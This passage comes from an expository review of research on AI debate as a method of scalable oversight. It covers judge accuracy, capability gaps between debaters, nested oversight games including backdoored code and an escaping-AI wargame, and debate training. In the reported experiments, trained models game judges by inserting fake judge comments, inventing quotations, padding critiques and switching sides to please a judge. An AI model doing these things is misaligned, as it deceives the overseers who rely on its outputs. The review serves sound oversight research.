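Gemini Pro 1.5 was both the main judge and the best debater. On the closed tasks, the weaker debaters were therefore less capable than this judge, and upgrading them only raised them to its level. A second judge, Gemini Pro 1.0, was less capable than the best debaters and gave broadly similar results.

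*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* tested a more relevant gap. Its GPT-3.5 judge was more accurate with GPT-4o debaters than with GPT-3.5 debaters. But a commenter worried that the judge had trained on GPT-4o's debates and may have found GPT-3.5's harder only because they were less familiar. Charlie George, who worked on the experiment, replied that the debaters' ratings were much the same with an untrained judge. That makes the ratings more credible, but the judge's accuracy may still have risen only because GPT-4o's debates were more familiar.

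More recent experiments have used much more capable debaters, but haven't always varied their skill. Carro and colleagues, for instance, used Claude Opus 4.5 in every debate, so their results can't show whether less capable debaters would have helped the judges more or less.

### Thirteen judges and thirteen debaters

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) makes a much wider comparison. It treats oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to keep a system in check, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past the Guard. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdini.

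They used 13 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o, and tried each one as judge with each one as debater. The results form a grid with one judge model for each row and one debater model for each column. This implies that the same model argued both sides, although the paper doesn't say so explicitly. Each debate had three rounds, and the debater called Alice always spoke first. The questions came from four datasets, with 20 from each:

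- QuALITY
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions
- PrOntoQA, which has artificial logic problems

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They also gave each model separate Elo ratings for judging and for debating, fitted to the results in the grid. On every dataset except BoolQ, judging ratings rose with general ability, while debating ratings stayed roughly flat. On BoolQ, both were mostly flat.

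GPT-4o has no higher a debating rating than a small Llama model. Unlike the rating in Khan and colleagues' tournament, this one rises when the judge picks the wrong answer more often. GPT-4o may make a much better case for the wrong answer than a small model would, but it also makes a much better case for the right one, and the two improvements cancel out. The flat line therefore shows only that judge accuracy hardly depended on which model debated itself. Engels and colleagues say they expected this because debate is adversarial.

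Engels and colleagues found that better debaters neither noticeably helped nor noticeably harmed the judge. This result is less favourable to debate than Khan and colleagues' finding that better debaters made judges more accurate. If that had happened here, debating ratings would have fallen as general ability rose. A plain-language post, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, nevertheless describes the two findings as similar.

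Their experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With 20 questions, one changed verdict moves a judge's accuracy by five percentage points, which is more than the gain from training that Arnesen and colleagues measured. Fitting a rating to many pairs of models averages out some of this noise, but every pair used the same 20 questions from each dataset.

Engels and colleagues also suggest that a specialised overseer "may remain effective even under the presence of extremely persuasive agents". Their evidence supports this only when each persuasive debater faces an equally persuasive opponent. They assume that the debaters oppose each other, but acknowledge that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

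### Nested oversight

Engels and colleagues use the ratings to study nested oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still more capable one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

To see why this might help, suppose that an overseer beats an equally capable system 99% of the time, a lead of about 800 Elo points. Suppose also that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill, both at overseeing and at getting past an overseer. A system 800 points more capable than the overseer cancels out this lead, so direct oversight works only half the time. One intermediate model splits the gap into two steps of 400 points. Each succeeds 91% of the time, so both succeed 83% of the time. Five steps of 160 points each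 raise the overall success rate to 88%. Using six steps lowers it slightly, because the extra chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

Nesting works in this example because a slightly more capable system is easier to oversee than a much more capable one. That wouldn't be true of debate if debating ratings were perfectly flat. The first judge would do equally well supervising the next model up or the most capable one, and each further step would only add a chance of failure, so a single step would be best. But Engels and colleagues find that the best number of steps for debate increases with the size of the gap, so their fitted line for debaters presumably slopes upwards a little.

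They also applied nested oversight to three other games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret opponent. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another tries to detect it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company and another plays its monitor. The table gives the estimated chance of success when the most capable system is 400 Arena points above the first overseer.

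| Game | Estimated success | Success with random play, according to Engels and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Almost never |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Almost never |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Almost never |

Debate looks four or five times as reliable as the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. The estimate for debate is therefore only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing. Nobody could safely rely on verdicts like these, and the comparison with the other games is misleading. (The random figure also seems doubtful for Backdoor Code, since a reviewer who flagged programs at random would catch about half the flaws.)

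The paper says that success at debate levels off at about 50%. Overseers in debate can always fall back on a single step and a coin toss, so the plain-language post can't be right about debate when it says that success in these games falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

The 51.7% is also an extrapolation. The models' Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so no pair was 400 points apart. The estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue without leveling off beyond the models tested.

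The judge's own weakness may matter more than its distance from the debaters, which would fit the earlier evidence. If debating ratings stay flat as ability rises but judging ratings increase, replacing the judge with one 400 points weaker lowers accuracy, while replacing both debaters with a model 400 points stronger changes little. A low estimate for a 400-point gap would then mostly reflect a weak judge.

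### Could very able debaters defend both sides equally well?

The judge's accuracy might not stay flat as the debaters improve, because sufficiently capable debaters might be able to defend any claim, true or false, so well that the judge couldn't tell which it was. Accuracy would then fall to chance even though the debaters were perfectly matched.

Suppose a model has a rating of 300 when it defends correct answers and 100 when it defends incorrect ones. In self-play, the judge is right 76% of the time. After an upgrade, the ratings are 900 and 860. The correct-side advantage has shrunk from 200 points to 40, so the judge is now right only 56% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the model's Elo rating would still see great progress, because the new model would beat the old one more than nine times in ten from either side.

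The judge could also become more accurate when both debaters improve. When two Go players improve equally, the one who starts from a winning position should win more reliably, because stronger players make fewer of the mistakes that lose a lead. In Irving and colleagues' theory, the correct answer is a winning position, but only if the judge meets the minimum standard of judging. With a weaker judge, the correct answer may be no easier to defend than the incorrect one.

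Today's correct-side advantage may partly reflect how developers train their models. Honesty training may leave models bad at arguing for the wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues warn that debate might not work with deceptive models. Training debaters to win from either side could remove that part of the advantage.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models argue better for positions they already hold, so the advantage may also come from belief rather than truth. On QuALITY, the debaters have read the story and usually know the answer, so what they believe is usually true. When the model gets a question wrong, both copies share the mistake, and the copy defending the wrong answer may have the advantage. Making the debaters equally capable does not prevent this.

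None of the comparisons below showed the judge's accuracy falling as matched debaters improved. This is the main evidence against the objection, but few of the debaters were much more capable than their judge.

| Experiment | Best debater compared with the judge, leaving aside hidden text | Effect of better matched debaters on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues, main judge | Same model | Rose |
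| Radhakrishnan | Versions of the same model | No strong effect |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Less capable | Rose by 4 points |
| Kenton and colleagues, hidden article | Same model | Rose slightly |
| Kenton and colleagues, closed tasks | Same model | Little change |
| GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4o | More capable | Rose, perhaps partly because of the judge's training |
| Engels and colleagues | Both less and more capable | Little change |

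The objection concerns judges who can't follow the debaters' reasoning, and only the last two rows and some of the secondary judges are relevant to that case. Those results are evidence against a version of the objection in which accuracy starts to fall as soon as the debaters overtake the judge, but they can't show whether it would fall if the gap were much wider.

Some results suggest possible limits. Arnesen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the upward trend that Khan and colleagues found continues among the GPT-4-level debaters. Khan and colleagues also found that extra rounds of debate didn't help their best judge and made the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo judge significantly less accurate after the second round. They infer that the dishonest debater became more persuasive to model judges as the debate went on, so giving both sides more chances to argue helped the dishonest side more.

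*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a judge's verdicts became less reliable during training. When the judge was deliberately weakened, its verdicts stayed most reliable if the debate included both a criticism and a rebuttal, and least reliable if it included neither. Training with the weakened judge and both turns improved the model's accuracy almost as much as training with the standard judge and only a criticism. The rebuttal therefore helped, which would be surprising if both sides were already equally persuasive.

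Carro and colleagues' experiment with human judges used some of the most capable debaters so far, and its results are mixed. The judges did only a little better than chance, but debate corrected many more false beliefs than it created, so truth still had some advantage. That advantage is hard to explain by debaters conceding, because they were forbidden to concede and told to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic. The low accuracy doesn't clearly support the objection, since the judges had little training and no verified quotations.

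Khan and colleagues think verified evidence is essential. Without it, a dishonest debater on QuALITY could invent a different version of the story, and a judge who hadn't read the original could not tell. They expect useful debates in other fields to need something similar, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. The objection is therefore most worrying where the judge can neither check the evidence nor follow the argument.

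Valentine proposed a more direct test, in which GPT-5 debates itself before a GPT-4 judge with all the same information, on questions that GPT-5 answers much better than GPT-4. If the debates didn't help GPT-4, he would become less confident in debate. To test the objection fully, researchers would also need to train the debaters to win from both sides, then repeat the experiment with several generations of debaters and the same judge. This would show whether the advantage of arguing the correct side shrinks as the debaters improve.

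## What happens when the debaters are not evenly matched?

In the comparisons so far, both debaters improved together. They become unevenly matched when only one gets a better model, or when two copies of the same model argue under unequal conditions.

### Different models on the two sides

The most direct test would pair a strong debater with a weak one and report judge accuracy separately for each assignment of sides. Published experiments from 2025 and 2026 rarely, if ever, do this. Carro and colleagues, for example, measured accuracy with identical debaters, as did *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*.

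The best evidence is still the tournament that Khan and colleagues ran for their 2024 paper. They published only each debater's average win rate over the two sides, but that average limits what the rate for each side could be. In the most lopsided match, Claude 2.1 argued both sides of each question against GPT-3.5-Turbo and won 86.5% of the debates. Even if it won every debate in which it argued for the correct answer, it must have won 73% of those in which it argued for the wrong one, because 86.5% is halfway between 73% and 100%. So when GPT-3.5-Turbo argued for the correct answer, the judge was right at most 27% of the time.

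By the same arithmetic, any debater with an average above 75% must have won most of the debates in which it argued the wrong side. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, this happened in four of the 40 matches.

| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's average | Judge accuracy when the weaker debater was honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2.1 (16 critiques) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (plain) | 86.5% | 27% at most |
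| GPT-4-Turbo (best of 4, 8 critiques) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 2) | 82.9% | 34% at most |
| GPT-4-Turbo (best of 32) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 8) | 81.9% | 36% at most |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 16) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (plain) | 77.4% | 45% at most |

In all four matches, the judge would have done better to toss a coin whenever the weaker debater had the correct answer.

Four is a cautious count, since no debater is likely to win every debate from the correct side. If arguing for the correct answer gives a 200-point Elo advantage, skill outweighs it when the stronger debater's average win rate exceeds about 70%, as it does in five matches. With a 100-point advantage, the threshold is about 63%, and seven matches exceed it. The tournament also paired debaters with similar records, so very unequal matches were rarer than under random pairing.

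When Claude 2.1 judged the same transcripts, only two matches had an average above 75%, and when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged them, none did. These weaker judges responded less to differences between debaters in general, which moved the averages closer to 50% and made the limit too loose to show anything. The lower counts therefore don't mean that weaker judges are safer with unequal debaters.

In the last row of the table, both debaters are GPT-3.5-Turbo. The only difference is that one submitted the best of 16 drafts, which GPT-4-Turbo, also the judge, chose. Debaters with the same weights are therefore evenly matched only if they also get the same computation and the same help.

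Instructions can also make copies of the same model unequal. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), a neutral debater faced a persuasive one in a single-turn debate, with the same family of models in every role, including the judge's. The five open models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and even the smaller ones could persuade the judge to accept false claims with high confidence. An honest debater who only states the answer can lose to an opponent who is no more capable but tries harder to persuade.

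In a small 2025 hackathon study by Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes, a much larger dishonest model debated a small critic, and debate did worse than no debate. The judge was another copy of the critic's model, so both gaps were large and we can't separate their effects.

### Arguing against one's own belief

Two copies of a model share the same beliefs, so when an experimenter assigns them opposite answers, one copy has to argue against what the model believes, even if both get the same instructions and the same amount of computation. Two different models can avoid this if they disagree, since each can defend its own view.

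*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, from October 2025, tested how much this matters. The researchers began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

The experiment then went as follows:

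1. Four models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times. The researchers treated a model's most common answer as its belief.
2. The models answered reworded versions of the questions. If any model changed its answer, the researchers dropped the question, which left 145.
3. Each model debated each of the others on every question, arguing both sides, with three turns of about 200 words per debate.
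4. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ranks below all four debaters on benchmark leaderboards, judged the debates.

The debaters differed a good deal in overall skill. When both sides wrote their arguments simultaneously, o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude. All four had a higher Elo rating when they defended their belief than when they opposed it.

The difference between how well a model argued for positions it believed and for those it rejected varied between models, and didn't consistently shrink as overall skill increased. In debates with alternating turns, it was fairly small for both o3, the strongest debater, and Gemini, one of the weaker ones, but large for GPT-4o. Claude and o3 had almost the same rating when defending their own beliefs. Most of o3's overall lead over Claude came from arguing better for positions it rejected. A single Elo rating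 combines both cases, so two models that look unequal on average may be well matched when each believes what it is arguing.

The judge had beliefs too, which is a serious weakness of the experiment. In the simultaneous debates, Haiku gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters on different sides, and on average it chose the same answer in 84.5% of them (the lowest possible figure is 50%). The researchers conclude that the judge's own beliefs probably played a substantial part, but they didn't measure them.

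This matters because language models often share moral opinions. For example, whenever keeping a promise meant breaking the law, the models put the law first. A debater who defended its own belief may therefore often have been defending Haiku's belief as well, and may have won because of this bias in the judge rather than a difference between the debaters.

Another part of the experiment gives this explanation some support. The researchers showed GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, and asked which was better. GPT-5-chat tended to prefer the argument against the model's belief, finding it clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that arguing against its belief takes a model more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments. But if those arguments were better and still lost more debates,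 Haiku may have agreed with the other side from the start. GPT-5-chat may also have been biased. Repeating the debates with judges that hold the opposite beliefs would help settle whether the judge's beliefs affected the results.

It is also hard to separate the effects of belief and truth on persuasion. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which a single persuader, either a person or a language model, tried to change someone's mind. In one experiment, arguing for the truth significantly helped human persuaders but not the models. The researchers note that the true position was always the one the models would have given in reply to a neutral question. Any advantage the models got from telling the truth in these experiments could therefore have come from arguing for what they already believed. The researchers add that the truth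 may have little advantage if a model isn't already inclined towards it, for example because its developers have biased it the other way.

### Speaking order and the last word

If debaters take turns, the second speaker has more chances to reply. With three turns each, the second speaker can answer all three of the opponent's speeches, while the first speaker can answer only two because the debate ends with the second speaker's last speech.

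*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* compared alternating turns with simultaneous ones. Each pair of models held 290 debates with alternating turns, and each model opened half. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more than the roughly 145 debates expected if order made no difference. The exception was o3 against Gemini. o3 won 76% of those debates, so the result probably depended less on who spoke second.

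The second speaker may also have had the better side, so this evidence for an order effect is not as strong as it looks. Before each of these debates, the researchers asked the first speaker which position it wanted to defend. They also described an imaginary judge to it, whose opinions they had deliberately chosen to conflict with the model's own. The models often switched to the position that this judge would like, which left the second speaker to defend the position that the first speaker believed.

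The real judge, Haiku, had no such opinions, because the researchers had told it only to be objective. If Haiku shared the models' usual beliefs, the first speaker had often given up the side Haiku preferred. The design can't show how much of the second speaker's advantage came from having the last word and how much came from the side it defended.

The format also affected the measured gaps between the debaters:

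| Debater | Elo rating, simultaneous turns | Elo rating, alternating turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 110.7 | 107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

Two models can look evenly matched in one format and unequal in another. GPT-4o was 53 points ahead of Gemini with simultaneous turns, but 6 points behind with alternating turns. The top two models hardly changed between formats.

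The order in which a judge reads the arguments can also bias the verdict, even when neither debater gets the last word. Khan and colleagues found that model judges tended to favour the answer in a particular position, A or B. The bias was largest for GPT-3.5-Turbo and much smaller for people. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers swapped positions, but was more than 98% confident both times.

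Judges who can end a debate whenever they like may also give one side the last word. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human judges could stop after any round. In 33% of their mistakes, they stopped after only one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters could not reply to the judge's final reasoning.

The scoring rule may have encouraged this. A judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p was the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and t was the number of extra rounds. A judge who was already 95% sure could gain at most 0.074 by becoming certain, so another round, which lowered the score by 0.05, was rarely worth it.

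### Assigned and chosen sides

When an experimenter assigns the answers, one debater may have to argue for an answer it knows is false. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded in this position, even when explicitly told not to. Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Debaters also conceded more often when another model criticised their drafts, presumably because criticism of a wrong answer was hard to rebut. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise its argument.

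How often debaters concede also depends on the subject. Khan and colleagues preferred QuALITY to exam questions such as those in MMLU partly because a long story usually contains quotations that seem to support the wrong answer. On an exam question, a debater defending the wrong answer may find nothing plausible to say.

Letting a debater choose its side should prevent half-hearted arguments, but it may create a different inequality. The debater that chooses first can take the answer that is easier to defend, so even equally capable debaters would have unequal cases. This would make the judge more accurate if the easier answer is usually true, but less accurate if it is only more popular.

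The October 2025 experiment shows why popularity is a concern. When the models knew nothing about the judge, they almost always chose the position they believed. When they read a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they switched sides much more often. The two OpenAI models switched more in debate than in consultancy, while Claude and Gemini switched more in consultancy. So a model's choice of side isn't a reliable sign of what it believes if it knows something about its audience.

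The consultancy results also suggest that believing a position matters more to a consultant's success than having chosen it. Consultants won more often when they argued for their own belief, whether they had chosen that side or the researchers had assigned it. Models that chose a position to please the imaginary judge still did worse than models assigned a position they believed. As in the debates, Haiku's own beliefs could explain some of this.

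### When the honest debater misses the evidence

Debaters who are equally skilled overall can still perform unequally in a single debate. Michael and colleagues saw this in a 2023 study that used human debaters because language models were still poor at debating. They recruited 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. The judges were right in 84% of debates. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

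The debater makes these mistakes, but they lower the judge's accuracy. As in the trial with the beginner lawyer, the decisive evidence never reaches the judge, so a better honest debater could have changed the same judge's verdict.

Such mistakes affected about 7% of all debates (46% of the 16% that judges got wrong). If better honest debaters had prevented them all, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 91%. The gain would probably be smaller, since some judges would still have been wrong after reading the missing evidence.

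Poor quotations from the honest debater, the most common cause of mistakes in Khan and colleagues' debates between language models, played a part in 67% of the human judges' wrong verdicts. That is about 8% of all debates, close to the figure for human debaters. Often the story had a quotation that clearly supported the correct answer or disproved the opponent's claim, and the honest debater didn't use it. The researchers could list several causes for one mistake:

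| What went wrong | Share of mistaken verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| The honest debater used evidence poorly | 67% |
| The honest debater didn't answer the opponent adequately | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily show the correct answer | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or overlooked evidence | 25% |
| The correct answer required a large inference | 14% |
| The debate was hard to follow | 9% |

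The problem occurred even though both sides used the same model and the same amount of computation. Finding a quotation that proves a point can be harder than finding one that seems to support a false answer.

Neither the 46% nor the 67% measures how much these lapses raise the chance of a wrong verdict. To measure that, the researchers would also need to know how often honest debaters missed good evidence in debates that judges decided correctly. Dishonest debaters surely missed opportunities too, but those lapses would mostly have led to correct verdicts, which this kind of analysis leaves out.

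Michael and colleagues expected more skilful debaters to make fewer of these mistakes. They expected the opposite in consultancy, where 52% of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A more skilful consultant would presumably be better at obscuring it.

### What the remedies can fix

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* still swaps the debaters' sides and averages the results, which fairly measures which debater is more persuasive. But this doesn't make any individual debate fairer, so when the weaker debater has the correct answer, the judge is just as likely to choose the wrong one as before.

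Swapping sides is more useful if the judge's two verdicts on each question stay separate. Suppose that arguing for the correct answer is worth 200 Elo points, and that the judge accepts an answer only if it wins both debates:

| Debater-debater gap | Questions with the same verdict twice | Accuracy on those questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 63% | 91% |
| 200 points | 50% | 91% |
| 400 points | 26% | 91% |

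Accuracy stays the same because the stronger debater argues for the correct answer in one debate and the incorrect answer in the other, so its extra skill cancels out. As the gap grows, however, the judge leaves more questions unanswered.

This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes in the two debates are independent. That is too optimistic, because the same judge has the same misconceptions in both. Haiku tended to choose the same answer whichever debater defended it, which shows that two matching verdicts may reflect only the judge's prior opinion.

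Swapping sides also doesn't help when the debaters are identical copies of one model. The new debate is another run of the old one, with one copy still arguing against the model's belief. The experimenter can only measure this inequality, by recording the model's belief before the debate and reporting accuracy separately for questions where that belief was right and where it was wrong.

Simultaneous turns are a better remedy for the effects of speaking order, since neither debater sees the other's speech before finishing its own. They also make it easy to correct for the position of the answers. Khan and colleagues showed each transcript to the judge twice, swapping the positions of the answers and arguments the second time, and averaged the verdicts. With alternating turns, swapping positions requires a new debate because each speech replies to the one before. However, simultaneous turns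 prevent either debater from answering anything new the other says in the final round. This limit applies equally to both sides, but it lets a dishonest debater save a misleading claim until the end.

Michael and colleagues compromised by having debaters give simultaneous opening statements and then take alternating turns. They also kept each speech hidden until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were. One debater still spoke last in every round, but random assignment made this equally likely to be the honest or the dishonest debater. Like swapping sides, this prevents bias in the average result but doesn't make each debate fair.

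Equal word limits counter the advantage that longer arguments have with model judges. Before Khan and colleagues introduced strict limits, they couldn't tell whether revising an argument had improved it or only lengthened it. Requesting a length wasn't enough, since Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested. In the main experiments, they asked for 100 words and rejected arguments with fewer than 70 or more than 150.

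Limits on length don't ensure that both sides can make their case equally well. An honest debater may need several quotations to establish something that the story only implies, while the opponent needs only one that appears to contradict it. This is a practical example of Kovařík and Carey's unfair questions, where one side has much more to prove. Longer limits might help with such questions, and 56% of Khan and colleagues' human judges said that longer arguments were easier to judge. But longer limits also give a model judge more opportunity to reward length instead of quality.

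None of these measures makes the weaker debater more capable. When an experimenter can't use the same model on both sides, they could give the weaker debater more computation. Khan and colleagues didn't propose this, but their results suggest it could work for small gaps. Plain Claude 2.1 won 42% of its debates against plain GPT-4-Turbo, and 55% when it used best-of-four selection and eight critiques.

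GPT-3.5-Turbo was harder to help. Even using the best of 16 drafts, it won only 42% of its debates against unaided Claude 2.1 when GPT-4-Turbo judged. But it won 50% of the same debates when Claude 2.1 judged, and 53% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. An experimenter would therefore have to set the handicap separately for each judge, and one that makes two debaters equally persuasive to a model might not do so for a person.

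## Which gap does debate training control?

Experimenters need handicaps only when the two sides use different models. In self-play training, one model argues both sides, so each update changes both debaters and neither can get ahead in general ability. The judge gains nothing from these updates and falls further behind the debaters.

Researchers can train the judge too, as in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. But they need correct answers or good human verdicts to train it on, and both are scarce for the questions debate is meant to help with.

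### One round of training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One round of training works like this:

1. The model, in the role of Alice, reasons about a problem in private and then writes out a solution with a final answer.
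2. The same model, in the role of Bob, reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times. Alice's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the better-rewarded solutions and critiques become more likely. The judge's weights stay fixed.

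A gap between the debaters would enter at the first two steps, but Alice and Bob share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts and roles. The debater-judge gap enters at step 3, where the judge's mistakes become rewards, and step 4 widens it. Working alone, the judge model solved 66.7% of the held-out validation problems. The debating model started slightly below that and reached 74.7%, about eight points above the judge.

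Sharing weights doesn't guarantee a balanced contest. In early runs with no length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The imbalance between the debaters came from a weakness in the judge that Bob's role let him exploit. The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them, but they concede that a short critique may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error.

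It is less clear how much both roles need training. In preliminary runs, having a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic. But the researchers also cite experiments with best-of-N selection instead of training, where optimising the critic added little.

### What the critique and the rebuttal add

The August 2026 experiments compare three versions of the training. In the first, the judge sees only Alice's solution. In the second, the judge also sees Bob's critique, and the third adds a rebuttal from Alice. A fourth model was trained on an answer key, with no judge, to show roughly the best result the others could achieve.

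The researchers wanted to know whether debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes and not by doing the task better. They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of incorrect answers it accepts, TN is the number of incorrect answers it rejects, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

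To see why this is useful, suppose that 70 of Alice's 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 15 of the 30 incorrect ones. Alice's average reward is 0.78 and the MCC is 0.44. Now suppose Alice learns to sound more convincing without solving any more problems, so the judge now accepts 69 correct answers and 27 incorrect ones. Her average reward rises to 0.96, but the MCC falls to 0.20.

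Something similar happened when the judge saw only the solution:

| Training | Judge's MCC during training | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solution only | Fell steadily | 72.6% |
| Solution and critique | Stable for much longer | 74.7% |
| Answer key, no judge | – | 77.3% |

Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising after her accuracy had begun to fall. She learned to add fake comments from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice showed none of these tricks late in training, although she still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

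The gain in peak accuracy was about two points, or 45% of the distance to the model trained on the answer key. The researchers put the probability that debate was better at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall and training should stop.

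The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when it read both a critique and a rebuttal. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, probably because the critique was already enough to keep its verdicts reliable.

With both turns, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's with a critique but declined at a similar rate, and Alice's accuracy ended up almost as high. So the rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge by slowing the decline in its reliability, but didn't bring it up to the standard judge's level. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level, though a less reliable judge also slows learning.

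The arguments themselves were less encouraging. In front of the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. This is some support for longer debates, but it is hard to predict whether the effect would last if the debaters were much further ahead of the judge.

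Another experiment shows more directly how the judge can limit the debaters' progress. The researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the answer key in two ways. Bob learned to classify her answers as correct or incorrect well when he was rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Persuasion may have been harder to learn because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

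Learning to persuade the judge can also be easier than learning mathematics. When the researchers trained models on only a fifth of the problems, the models' mathematical skill on new problems suffered more than their ability to win the judge's approval. The researchers suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a debater that finds a weakness in the judge on a few questions could use it on many others.

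The evidence isn't all favourable. The researchers describe concurrent work by another team in which accuracy rose but reward hacking got worse as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. They think their results differ because they used harder problems and more capable models. Both teams used mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, and a judge may find it harder to resist a plausible argument on less clear-cut questions.

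### What a safety case needs from each relation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The AI works in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper after perhaps 12 hours. The developers then reset the data centre.

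Their argument is that debate training makes the AI's answers correct in all but a small share of cases, and that continued training during deployment keeps the share small. Since it would take many bad actions to do serious harm in this setting, a few errors are tolerable. The first part of the argument makes a separate assumption about each capability relation:

| Relation | What the safety case assumes | Proposed evidence | Remaining doubt |
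| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debater and debater | Training has brought both close to their best possible play | A proof that such debaters can exist with realistic computing power, and signs that training has converged | Training may have settled on mediocre play |
| Debaters and judge | The judge's systematic errors are limited | Trial debates on questions with known answers | Nobody knows how few errors would be few enough |

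The debaters must be in an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy. Parity alone doesn't ensure this. The debaters also don't need equal computing power. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate and allows the estimator to need more computing power than the prover, as long as the difference grows only polynomially.

The August 2026 researchers looked for signs of convergence by pitting Alice and Bob against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved consistently for about the first 40% of training, and Bob for roughly the first 25%. After that, their results were fairly stable, with no clear sign that the two were cycling through strategies that beat each other in turn. This is useful evidence that the debaters had converged, but it can't establish a global equilibrium because opponents from the same training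 run may all have missed the same better strategy.

On the judge's side, Buhl and colleagues assume that a model will simulate human verdicts, so they need to limit systematic errors both in the human judgements and in the model's imitation of them. They expect random errors to cancel out over training, but they expect limiting the systematic ones to be one of the hardest parts of the argument. They suggest giving the human judges better tools or letting debaters block claims that people tend to judge wrongly. Elasky and colleagues say their experiments test a narrower prerequisite, whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal.

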